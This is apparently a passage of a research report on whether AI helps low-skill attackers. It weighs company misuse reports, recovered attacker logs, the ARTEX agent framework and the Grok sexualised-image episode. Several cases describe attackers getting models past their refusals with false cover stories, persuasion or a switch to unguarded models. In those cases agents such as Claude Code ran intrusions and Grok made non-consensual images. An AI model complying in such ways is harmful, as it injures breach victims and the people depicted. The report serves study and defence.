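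The 80 to 90 per cent figure also measures the share of the work, not its difficulty. If the remaining 10 to 20 per cent includes the steps that a novice would get wrong, most novices would still fail. Anthropic concluded in 2025 that less experienced groups could "potentially" carry out attacks like this.

By September 2026, Anthropic was more definite. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, and that free frameworks now reproduce much of what the espionage group had to build. If so, beginners can increasingly download tools that replace the skill that set the group apart in 2025.

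### Who never appears in the records

A company sees only what happens on its own models, so someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no record with any provider. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different companies' models at different points in an operation. A person who writes malware with one model and plans the break-in with another could look like a minor problem to each company.

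The person using an account also isn't always its owner. Anthropic's September report describes a criminal trade in stolen API keys, which are codes that let a program use a model at the key owner's expense. When attackers use a stolen key, their activity appears to come from the legitimate customer. One politically motivated hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* summarises Google's finding that underground prices for compromised AI access more than doubled in 2026, so demand for this kind of cover seems to be growing. Careful and well-connected criminals are probably more likely than beginners to use stolen keys, so beginners may be overrepresented among the accounts that companies catch.

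These records provide little evidence about misuse of the most capable models. In its September report, Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models, which it attributes to their safeguards. Attackers may also have found cheaper models sufficient, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

Anthropic is also judging its own product. It picked the accounts, wrote the summaries, designed the score and interpreted the results, and outsiders can't re-score the cases because they don't have the conversations. A company has reasons to play down the harm its product does, but one that markets itself as safe may also benefit from showing that the threat is serious and that it is catching the people responsible. It isn't clear whether these incentives bias the results, or in which direction. Independent researchers could check by scoring a random sample of the accounts themselves,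 under confidentiality, without knowing which half of the year each came from.

### New abilities or faster work

OpenAI's reports mostly describe people doing familiar things more efficiently. Its October report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), found that attackers were adding AI to their existing routines rather than building new ones around it. Some accounts in the hacking cases tried to develop password stealers and a program to control victims' computers remotely. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) links those accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups, so they are poor examples of people who previously had no access to hacking skills.

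OpenAI's later reports have had less to do with hacking. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, February 2026) presents case studies of romance scams, other fraud and covert influence campaigns. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes an October 2026 report about propaganda. Russian operatives used ChatGPT to help run a fake research centre in Latin America, but much of what the centre published was original work by local employees who apparently didn't know who they were working for. Fraud and propaganda need less technical skill than hacking, so AI probably has less of a skill barrier to remove there, though it can still save a great deal of labour.

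Google has made stronger claims about new abilities, though not consistently. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported in November that attackers had moved beyond productivity gains and were using malware that calls on AI to change its behaviour while it runs. Three months later, Google again described productivity gains, in researching targets, deceiving victims and developing malware. In May 2026, Google reported the first case in which it believed an attacker had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, which targets a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google may have prevented that by finding it first.

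A zero-day exploit is the best candidate for something an attacker couldn't have done without AI, because finding an unknown flaw and turning it into a working attack normally takes an expert. But a single exploit doesn't show whether the person behind it was a beginner or a professional who used AI to save a few weeks.

The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers increasingly moving from basic prompting to autonomous systems made up of several agents. CyberInsider reports an example from the September edition, in which a criminal used such a system to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in under six hours. The gain here is mainly speed, and The National CIO Review likewise attributes attackers' current advantage to efficiency.

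Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, interprets the September findings as evidence that AI helps attackers with few resources. Many of these attackers may be skilled but short of labour, which agents supply whether or not they also supply expertise.

CyberInsider notes that Google's evidence also draws on the work of Mandiant, the company's incident response business, which investigates break-ins. This gives it an advantage over Anthropic's study, because these investigations can detect attackers who used another company's model or ran their own. They have a selection problem too, since they include only victims who noticed the attack and called for help.

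The section on attackers' use of AI in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) relies on Anthropic's data. Guru and colleagues explain that they gave Verizon 11 months of this data and then extended the period to 12 months for their own study. Because the two share data, agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

Verizon also examined how unusual the techniques were. According to TechTarget, less than 2.5 per cent of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques. theCUBE Research reports that phishing made up 44 per cent of the AI-assisted methods for getting into a network. CGTN (2026) quotes Verizon as concluding that AI was mainly "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect". Verizon added that this judgement might already be out of date, and its data did not cover Mythos.

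Verizon measured whether a technique was new to the world, not whether it was new to the attacker, so its finding is not reassuring about low-skill attackers. Script kiddies did plenty of damage with methods that every professional knew. If AI let thousands of beginners use standard malware for the first time, the share of uncommon techniques would stay close to zero. The finding is better news for well-defended organisations, which can already recognise most of these methods, than for those without basic protections.

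Anthropic makes the boldest claim in its September report, where a heading states that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. According to CyberScoop's summary, the report says AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers had over lone criminals. Anthropic measures uplift by speed, scale and depth, which mixes faster work with new abilities, and it had to estimate what each attacker could have done without AI. It also warns that the cases are the most notable ones it found and "aren't typical misuse".

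Many of the people in those cases were not beginners. One group was a Russian espionage operation with custom malware. Another included two computing students in China, one of whom had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. Their automated research produced more than a dozen possible zero-day flaws in a month, but they seem to have known what to look for.

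The suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for data theft and extortion, are a more relevant case. Anthropic found that these operators often gave the AI a general goal and may not have understood the systems they were stealing from. In one case, they went from a single stolen password-like token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. The AI seems to have replaced knowledge as well as labour, at least for the technical part of the job, though the operators still knew which data was valuable and how to extort money for it.

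The case that comes closest to showing an amateur gaining a new ability is that of the French-speaking hacker who used stolen keys. With Claude's help, the hacker developed an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and used it against at least four sites. They also took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. Anthropic describes the hacker as a low-level activist operating like an advanced hacking group. But the hacker had built a custom program to search for exposed keys, so they may already have been a capable programmer.

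## Documented attacks by low-skill users

It is hard to tell from a company's account records whether someone like the French-speaking hacker could have written the same code alone. Logs from an attacker's own computers show more because they include what the person asked for, what they failed to understand and what the agent did next. Several sets of these logs came to light in 2026, mostly because the attackers were careless.

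### One man, two agents and 14 companies

The most detailed logs come from a man who used AI agents to break into at least 14 companies. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, a post by the security research group OALABS, describes how the group obtained them. In June 2026, a friend of the researchers found that the man had taken over a server and was using it to attack others. Before cleaning the server, the friend copied the attacker's working folder, which contained functioning installations of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, with records of more than 1,000 sessions. There were so many that the researchers had Claude write a program to sort through the sessions.

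The attacker stole his copy of Claude Code from a software developer who had been running it on a rented server to build websites. He broke into the server on 2 February 2026 and two weeks later copied its entire contents to a machine he controlled. Help Net Security reports that his folder also held other people's Claude installations, so he probably did this routinely, and other people were probably paying for much of his computing.

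He then used the agents, mostly Claude Code and occasionally Codex, to attack companies. His instructions were often only a few words long, in effect telling the agent to look into a target. The agent identified which of the company's systems were reachable from the internet, looked for likely weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, confirmed that it had gained access, and collected data and passwords. The models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, were at least a generation behind the best available.

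After each break-in, Claude wrote a report on how it had gained access and what the stolen data might be worth. The attacker also had it rank his victims by estimated value in a document titled "Goldmine". The agents rarely refused, and most refusals came when he asked how to make money from the data. He eventually got a list of options anyway, including extortion, selling access to other criminals and direct theft.

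According to HEAL Security, the attacker copied an encrypted wallet file from a system that held close to 70 bitcoin. He then asked Claude to design a way to guess the password using 14 computers he had already taken over, some of them government servers. Fourteen similar computers can guess at most 14 times as fast as one, but each random lower-case letter added to a password makes it 26 times as hard to guess, so even a well-designed attack would not have opened the wallet unless the owner had chosen a weak password. Nothing in the logs confirms that he stole any money or sold any data.

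He also identified himself by asking Claude to edit his résumé, which included his full name, location and education. Later, while checking whether someone had hacked one of his own machines, he confirmed his home internet address. The researchers believe he is a young man living in Addis Ababa.

He supplied the intent and the stolen accounts, gave a false explanation of what the work was for, and kept going for hundreds of sessions. The agents did nearly all the technical work. Neither he nor the agents kept his identity out of the logs or found a reliable way to turn stolen data into cash, the two parts of the crime that depend least on programming.

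OALABS judged the attacker's skill mainly from his instructions. Short, vague instructions are weak evidence of low skill, because an expert who trusts an agent may also leave out details. The résumé shows carelessness, but skilled criminals can be careless too. Over many sessions, the agent repeatedly had to supply the structure of the attack as well as the code, which is more convincing evidence.

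One objection to RAND's retest is that it used practice systems with no real owners. This case answers that objection, because an attacker with little apparent expertise got into 14 real companies using models older than Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in that retest. It doesn't show that he could have got into a well-defended company.

### Skilled and unskilled users in recovered logs

Cisco's threat research group, Talos, studied AI chat logs from a much wider range of attackers in August 2026. The hackers had accidentally exposed the logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Some wanted malicious software written for them, others wanted to run larger criminal campaigns, and many were looking for security flaws to report or exploit.

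Cisco Talos concluded that a person's existing skill "largely determines" what they can accomplish with AI. Novices produced malicious tools that technically worked but did little, and could not improve or repair them. Skilled people built systems that surprised the researchers.

One of the novices wanted software for denial-of-service attacks, which knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic from many hijacked devices. The novice claimed to be testing the defences of a home network, and the model wrote the software. The novice's questions suggested little understanding of how it worked. When devices failed to connect, the novice could only describe the problem and ask for another version.

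The devices turned out to be Android televisions, and the operator seemed to control nearly 2,000 of them. The model began to object as more televisions connected, but it had already provided the basic software. After that, the operator had to persuade it to make each repair.

A clumsy tool like this can still do damage. If each television could send 10 megabits per second (an invented figure), together they could send 20 gigabits per second, enough to overwhelm most small websites that lack specialist protection. However, Cisco Talos says only that the operator could start paid attacks, and doesn't report that any took place. It is also unclear how the operator got control of the televisions, so the AI may have provided the software to command them without helping to hijack them.

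Knowing the criminal trade can partly make up for not knowing how to program. Another operator ran a bulk email business that tested tens of millions of old addresses to see which still worked. Cisco Talos rated the operator as intermediate to advanced at running email campaigns, but novice to intermediate at software. AI built and ran almost the whole system, sometimes after the operator simply told it to do everything.

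The result was impressive but badly flawed. Every message in the recorded period failed a standard check of an email's origin, so Gmail began to limit the operator's mail. In a substantial share of the sessions, the AI was fixing problems that its own earlier changes had caused. The operator noticed when statistics looked implausible and had the AI investigate. One report listed all 2,050 messages as delivered, which someone who had never run a mailing operation might have believed.

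Two people used the model for what was nominally the same task, earning bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who find and report flaws in their systems. One, apparently a legitimate researcher, gave the model a file that set out which systems were in bounds, what each type of flaw was worth and what evidence to keep. The model produced more than 40 documented findings, each with a draft report. The other, who was much less capable, asked for serious flaws of every kind at once, complained about the results and told the model to be more creative. Cisco Talos thinks that reports from people like the second are probably of little value, and that these people couldn't answer follow-up questions without asking the agent.

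The two people worked on different targets, and the model objected more often to the second person's requests, so this is not a controlled comparison. Some of the difference in objections is due to skill, because a person who knows how professional testing works can describe a task properly.

Persistent but poorly judged attacks wasted a lot of effort. One junior security tester had AI make about 1.9 million password guesses against a website, and none worked. By contrast, the operators of a system called Hephaestus broke into a series of organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia. They divided attacks among more than a dozen specialised agents and could leave the system to run from the first survey of a target to lasting access.

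Cisco Talos used the same recovered logs and files to assess both people's skill and what they had achieved. It inferred skill from their questions, the quality of their code and how they responded to errors. This can make skill look more important than it is, because someone whose project fails will tend to look like a novice. The sample also favours careless people, since careful ones do not leave their logs in public. Even the skilled attackers in the sample made that mistake, and better ones may be missing.

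### Does skill still matter?

The conclusion doesn't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's study of banned accounts, which found that skill was only weakly related to risk, because the two studies measured different things. Cisco Talos looked at what people had managed to produce, while Anthropic scored the person's threat profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact. Guru and colleagues describe skill as a weak predictor of how much uplift a model might give someone, which is separate from how much that person achieves.

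Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measures how far an attack gets. A novice reaches 5 without AI and 40 with it, while an expert reaches 50 without AI and 85 with it. Both gain 35 points, so skill does not predict uplift, yet with AI the expert gets more than twice as far as the novice. A study of uplift and a study of results would therefore seem to disagree about whether skill matters, though both would be correct.

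An attack's potential impact can also differ a lot from its actual impact. The man in Addis Ababa had data from 14 companies and a wallet worth a large sum, so his case would presumably score high on both the model's contribution and potential harm. However, he is not known to have made any money.

Guru and colleagues tested whether their ranking depended on the skill ratings by recalculating every score without them. The order hardly changed. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.96, and the six highest-scoring accounts stayed in the same order. This may be because the skill rating made up only a small part of the total score.

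Some disagreement remains over how much AI helps low-skill attackers. Guru and colleagues expect that people with little skill will be able to build and run expert-level systems of agents, and that methods of ranking attackers by sophistication will then fail. But the novices Cisco Talos observed had trouble maintaining a single tool, and the elaborate systems belonged to skilled attackers.

The Cisco evidence is more relevant to what people actually achieve, but it consists of selected examples, with no count of how many novices failed or succeeded. Anthropic has data on 832 accounts but little information about what happened after the conversations ended. Most plausibly, skill still has a large effect on how far an attacker gets, but breaking into a poorly protected company now takes very little skill. Ready-made systems could reduce the effect of skill on how far attackers get.

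### The ransomware seller

A year earlier, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described a seller based in Britain who sold such ready-made tools but did not seem able to write them. The seller had advertised ransomware on criminal forums since at least January 2025. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for unlocking them. The basic program cost $400, a full kit with a control panel cost $800, and a tool for disguising malicious programs cost $1,200.

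Anthropic judged the seller's skill by an apparent dependence on Claude. The seller did not seem able to write the encryption, get around security software or fix problems without it. However, skilled people can also depend on AI. The same report describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who relied heavily on Claude to write code but understood well how Windows works. Many good programmers now let AI write most of their code, and their logs would also be full of requests for code. Basic questions and helplessness when something breaks are better signs of a novice.

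Anthropic calls the ransomware capable and the marketing successful, but it gives no number of sales or victims. If the ransomware did sell, the seller's lack of skill may matter less than the buyers'. Experts have long packaged tools for novices, but in this case a novice would be supplying other novices. A buyer with $400 could use the program without ever talking to an AI model, so a study of AI accounts would miss that person.

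North Korea's remote-work fraud, also described in Anthropic's 2025 report, allows a rough comparison with the time before AI. North Korean workers had long taken jobs at foreign technology companies under false identities to raise money for the government. They used to need years of training at specialised institutions, which probably limited how many the regime could send. By 2025, Anthropic was finding workers who held engineering jobs while asking Claude what simple lines of code meant. These workers had a state organisation behind them, and using a chatbot to do office work is easier than using one to break into a computer system. Still, the comparison gives better reason than usual to think that AI replaced a skill people once had to learn.

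### Weak passwords on 600 firewalls

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) reports that a Russian-speaking individual or small group got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. These devices control what passes in and out of an organisation's network. The attacker succeeded on this scale by trying only easy things. Some of the affected organisations owned several of the devices.

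The devices' owners had left the login pages open to the internet, with weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication. The investigators did not see the attacker exploit any flaws in the devices themselves. The attacker then used passwords stored on the devices to enter the networks behind them. The attacker copied the complete database of user credentials in several organisations and also targeted backup systems, as criminals often do before deploying ransomware.

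The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan the attacks and write many tools. In one case, the attacker gave an AI service a full map of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked how to reach more of the network.

AWS rated the attacker's skill as low to medium, and its reasons are more persuasive than those given in most of these cases. Much of the evidence comes from the attacker's own notes, left on a publicly accessible server, which record repeated failures whenever conditions differed from the AI's plan. The attacker could run standard tools but could not repair a failed attack or think of another approach, and moved on when a system was well protected. The investigators also cite the poor quality of the code, which had pointless comments and was written with more attention to appearance than function. This is weaker evidence, because a skilled person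 in a hurry might also leave AI-written code untidied.

Amazon says an operation of this size would once have needed a larger and more skilled team. This is plausible for the tools used inside the networks but less convincing for the initial break-ins, because attackers were using automated tools to guess weak passwords long before language models existed.

Cisco Talos studied a Turkish-speaking operator who found 814 file-sharing programs that anyone could log in to, mostly because their owners had kept the default password. The operator installed cryptocurrency-mining software on the computers running these programs and had as many as 582 of them mining at once. Payment records confirm that the scheme made money. The operator used AI constantly for other work on the same servers, but none of the recovered conversations connects AI to this scheme. An investigator who knew only that the attacker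 was a heavy AI user might easily have counted the scheme as an AI-enabled crime.

### The Mexican government breach

The largest theft attributed to a lone attacker using AI is one of the most disputed. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) reports that someone broke into at least nine Mexican public bodies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, took over hundreds of internal systems and stole 195 million citizen records. The figures come from Gambit Security, an Israeli company. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the records can't each belong to a different living person. SC Media lists taxpayer records, civil registry files and voter lists among the stolen material, and the same person could appear in all three.

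Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes a news account of the attack. The attacker asked Claude in Spanish to find weaknesses, write programs to exploit them and automate the theft. Claude first warned about malicious intent but eventually complied, and ran thousands of commands on government networks.

Mexico's tax authority and its electoral institute dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media, though public bodies have an obvious reason to do so. Gambit had a commercial reason to publicise a dramatic case, as it released the research alongside an announcement of $61 million in funding, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). Anthropic investigated, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts, which supports the claim that the attacker used Claude this way but does not confirm how many records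 the attacker took from government systems.

There is little evidence that the attacker was unskilled. The attacker's identity is unknown, and public accounts describe one person acting alone, but working alone doesn't show a lack of skill. According to Expert Insights, the attacker combined manual techniques with AI automation, which made the intrusions much faster. Someone who can do part of an intrusion by hand is probably not a beginner. The case is better evidence that AI lets one capable person do the work of several than that it lets an amateur hack a government.

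### ARTEX

ARTEX, a free program that turns ordinary AI models into hacking agents, has prompted the strongest official claims about unskilled attackers. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), its developer released it in July 2026. It doesn't include an AI model, so the user connects it to one. The user then describes a goal in ordinary language, and a group of agents carries it out.

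The FBI warned in November that ARTEX allows people with "minimal technical expertise" to run complex attacks on many targets at once. Some intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026) quotes Guillaume Valadon of the security company GitGuardian saying that even his grandmother, who doesn't own a laptop, could use it. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike, another security company, told ABC News that attackers now need only intent. Attackers used ARTEX against South Korean financial institutions and took the personal information of about 67,000 people.

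These judgements are about the tool, and nobody seems to have assessed the skill of its users. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that both criminals and nation-states have used ARTEX. State hackers aren't using it to make up for a lack of expertise. Professionals who wanted to work faster may therefore be responsible for some of its best-known successes, even though a novice could operate it.

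Researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet by early November. The program spread quickly, but this figure isn't a count of attackers. The developer said the program was for authorised security testing, and some installations may belong to testers, researchers or curious people who never attacked anyone. The figure also excludes installations behind a firewall. Leaving a control panel exposed suggests inexperience, though installing the program and connecting it to a model takes some competence.

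The alert originally said that an attack on customers of a cloud backup service had "enabled access" to more than 2,250 organisations' accounts. A reprint six days later, JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), refers instead to attempted sign-ins, which may not have succeeded.

ARTEX has clear limits. Meyers told ABC News that it exploits familiar types of weakness, but faster and in greater volume than a person could. The FBI describes its activity as noisy enough to set off alarms, and security software blocked some of its attempts to spread within a network. Still, an attack may finish before anyone responds. A novice using ARTEX would probably have the most success against organisations that have not fixed known weaknesses and have no one watching for alarms at night.

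The developer denied responsibility for crimes committed with the program and took the code down in October. By then other people had copied, translated and adapted it, and a commercial version was available. Expert toolkits reached script kiddies the same way in the 1990s, but those tools generally worked only on the weaknesses their authors had in mind. ARTEX users can connect it to a better model when one comes out, without understanding how the tool or the model works.

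### Attempts nobody sees

It is hard to tell from a known attack how many other people tried and failed. If five novices succeeded out of 50 who tried, the success rate would be 10 per cent, which would suggest that almost anyone with a motive is now dangerous. If 50,000 tried, the rate would be 0.01 per cent, which would suggest that novices remain mostly harmless and that the main question is how many more will try.

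A few records include the number of targets as well as the number of successes:

| Attacker | Source | Targets | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French-speaking collector of passwords and keys | Cisco Talos | 9,180 systems on a target list | Data from 54 | 0.6% |
| Turkish-speaking cryptocurrency miner, second type of program | Cisco Talos | More than 8,800 login pages | 68 | 0.8% |
| French-speaking political hacker | Anthropic | 42 organisations | At least 14 | 33% |

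The first two attackers went through long lists of strangers, where a success rate below 1 per cent can be enough. The political hacker targeted chosen organisations and got into a third of them. None of the three was clearly a beginner. Cisco Talos rated both of its operators as intermediate at running attacks and weaker at programming. These rates also measure success per target, not how many attackers fail entirely, and those who do are unlikely to appear in any report.

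The way investigators find cases also distorts the record. Exposed logs or files led them to the 14-company attacker, the FortiGate attacker, the people in the Cisco study and, according to Claims Journal, the Mexican breach. Novices are probably more careless, so they may make up a larger share of the known cases than of all attackers who use AI. Skilled attackers who keep their logs private could be doing far more damage without anyone connecting it to AI.

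Working out what would have happened without AI is harder still. If AI multiplies a person's chance of success by *R*, and never causes anyone to fail who would otherwise have succeeded, the share of AI-assisted successes that would not have happened without it is 1 − 1/*R*. If *R* is 1.5, AI was necessary for a third of the successful attacks, and if *R* is 10, it was necessary for 90 per cent. *R* can't be estimated from a single case, because the attacker tried only with AI. It can't be estimated from the hacking trials with novices either, because they tested chatbots on practice targets, while these attackers used agents on real ones.

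Logs give some evidence of what attackers could do without AI, because they record what a person does when the AI stops helping. When the model objected to working on the television network, the person using it kept arguing with it instead of writing the code. The FortiGate attacker moved to another victim when the AI's plan failed. Both reactions suggest that these people could not have done the technical work themselves, though they might have been able to buy the same tools from another criminal.

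The attackers might also have been able to use a different model. One Spanish-speaking attacker in the Cisco Talos study met resistance from a mainstream model while looking for flaws in apps that handle cryptocurrency. The attacker switched to a model without safeguards, which did the work quickly, and in at least one case copied an app's database of more than 1,300 users. According to the FBI, most of the attackers' ARTEX installations that researchers examined ran on Chinese models, especially cheap ones from DeepSeek. So even when an attacker plainly depended on one company's model, the attack might still have succeeded without it.

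## Mass image abuse with simple requests

In January 2026, people on the social network X used Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make millions of sexualised pictures, many of them from photos of real people. They needed only one-sentence requests and no technical skill. Because they made these requests in public, researchers could count much more of this misuse than of novices' failed attempts to hack companies with AI agents, whose number is unknown. X then restricted the feature twice within a week, so the episode is a rough natural experiment in how abuse changes when it becomes almost effortless and then slightly harder.

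### From December to the restrictions

Grok has a public account on X. Anyone could reply to a photo, mention the account and ask for a change, and the altered picture would appear in the same thread. X offered this for free with daily limits, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). AI Forensics, a non-profit, found in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) that people increasingly used the feature during December 2025 to undress people in photos.

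Use rose sharply on 31 December, after Musk shared two Grok images of this kind, including one of himself. In the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds from Grok's account between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 from the previous nine days.

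Nobody became more skilled in those nine days, and the technology had not changed much. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), AI Forensics' first analysis, found that about half of 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal clothing. Most of the 14-fold rise therefore probably came from more people trying, or the same people trying more often. This conclusion isn't certain, because the sample overlaps with the first two days of the surge and xAI had launched a new image-altering feature in late December.

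On 8 or 9 January (accounts differ), X limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced technical measures to stop the account from producing pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Governments had started to act by then. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), reports that it contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January. The EU opened a case on 26 January (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

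### How many images there were

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had posted over 11 days, and used AI to help classify them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH counted 12,995 images in the sample as sexualised, or 65 per cent, which scales up to about 3 million.

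Conger and colleagues used two AI models to sort 525,000 images from the first week of January, and people checked a selection. They conservatively estimated that 41 per cent of Grok's images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

There are two other estimates for single days. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a 24-hour count by Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies deepfakes. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* quotes a much lower figure from Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content. Converting all four to the same unit makes them easier to compare:

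| Estimate | Period | What they counted | Average per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 190 |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | 140 |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | 110 |
| Copyleaks | 31 December | Sexualised images without consent | 1 |

The first three figures agree to within a factor of two, despite covering different days and using different definitions. Copyleaks looked only at its own stream of images from the first day and called its figure conservative, so the figure is not really an estimate of the total.

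Sampling error has little effect on CCDH's main result, because a random sample of 20,000 gives the 65 per cent figure to within about 0.7 points. The definition of "sexualised" matters far more, because CCDH included people in swimwear. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that CCDH did not assess whether the people shown had consented. Some of the 3 million must be pictures that people wanted of themselves.

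That share is probably small. Bouchaud found that 95 per cent of posts mentioning Grok were replies, nearly all of them to someone else's post, although some of these users were only asking questions. More direct evidence comes from a later study, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), in which only 57 of 1,526 requests for intimate images came from users who presented themselves as the person shown.

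The estimate for children is less precise. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of people who were probably children and scaled this up to an estimate of about 23,000 for the 11-day period. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but 23,000 is the middle of the range, and CCDH's category of sexualised images is not a legal one.

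### What happened after the restrictions

AI Forensics made the best measurement of what changed when X began requiring a subscription. Verified users, who generally pay for that status, made 22 per cent of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. The share of images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to below 10 per cent by 13–14 January.

If verified users kept making images at the same rate, these figures imply that the total fell by roughly 78 per cent and the number showing people in minimal clothing by about 96 per cent. The assumption could be wrong in either direction, since some people may have subscribed to keep access while others lost interest or were scared off. Conger and colleagues also report that the subscription rule significantly reduced the number of images, but give no figure.

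The subscription rule probably doesn't explain the drop in the share of these images. It could do so only if they had made up just 10 per cent of subscribers' images all along, compared with 61 per cent of everyone else's. More likely, X changed what the account would produce before it announced the new measures.

So a small obstacle may have stopped most of these users. A subscription costs money and ties a payment method to the account, which could worry anyone who expects a complaint. But X restricted everyone at about the same time, in the middle of a public outcry, and the craze might have faded anyway. The measurements can't distinguish between these causes.

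Some of the abuse also moved to, or continued on, Grok's separate app and website, out of public view. Both stayed open, and the app still made images without a subscription. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, and was more explicit than anything the Grok account had posted on X. The finding doesn't show how many people switched from X, because there is no count from before January for comparison.

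Fontana and colleagues studied what remained on X by repeatedly sampling Grok's public replies between 19 February and 27 March. They collected about 2 million conversations, of which 50,041 contained an image they could analyse. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as likely abuse, and a person confirmed 1,526, or about 3 per cent of the conversations with images.

The figures of half of Grok's images and 3 per cent don't show that abuse fell, because the second measures something much narrower. The first covered minimal clothing, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests for intimate images of real people that Grok had fulfilled. They also say that their data can't show a trend. The share of Grok activity involving images is a better comparison. In late December at least a quarter of the posts mentioning Grok were requests for images, whereas only about 2.5 per cent of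 the conversations in the later sample contained an image from Grok. These two measures also differ, but a tenfold gap is hard to explain by definitions alone.

The remaining 1,526 cases of abuse came from 839 users, and the nine most active users accounted for a fifth of the cases. Most users appeared only once, though, so casual abuse hadn't disappeared.

Grok's safeguards also still had gaps. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images when users said the people in them had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit material still on Grok's own platform.

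Legal consequences have come much more slowly than the images did. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated in October, lists the case as open, with no findings yet on whether X broke its duties on illegal content. The European case was also undecided in early December. Vergnolle notes that X had filed three annual risk reports under EU law without assessing Grok in any of them. In November, Oregon and Virginia sued over the images, and Virginia alleged that Musk's companies had seen a chance to profit by allowing them.

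### Image editing and "nudify" apps

Grok gave people almost no new ability to fake sexual images. Long before Grok, people who were good with editing software could make them by hand, and "nudify" apps and websites, which use AI to undress a person in a photo, had already removed the need for that skill. Fontana and colleagues cite earlier studies of 20 such websites and 29 such apps.

The objection is right about ability but leaves out cost and speed. If a skilled editor needed half an hour to make a convincing fake (an invented figure), making 1.8 million would take 900,000 hours, or 12,500 editors working eight hours a day for all nine days. Grok's users did it for free in spare moments. Conger and colleagues compare Grok's output with MrDeepFakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Grok's account posted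 about 42 times as many items in nine days, though the totals aren't equivalent because a video takes more work than a picture and most of the forum's material was presumably more explicit.

Compared with nudify apps, Grok mainly saved users steps. Fontana and colleagues describe four steps for the apps: finding a tool, getting and uploading a photo of the target, making the image in private, and posting it somewhere else. On X, users could do all of this with a single reply. If half the interested people gave up at each step, cutting four steps to one would by itself produce eight times as many images from the same group.

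Convenience also changes who the victims are. Few people would pay an expert to fake a picture of someone who isn't famous, but a free tool can be used against anyone. Gemini, the Google model that Bouchaud used to classify the images, recognised a public figure in only 6 per cent of them. Fontana and colleagues estimated that 23 per cent of the targets in their cases were private individuals, though their model classified people's public roles correctly only about half the time.

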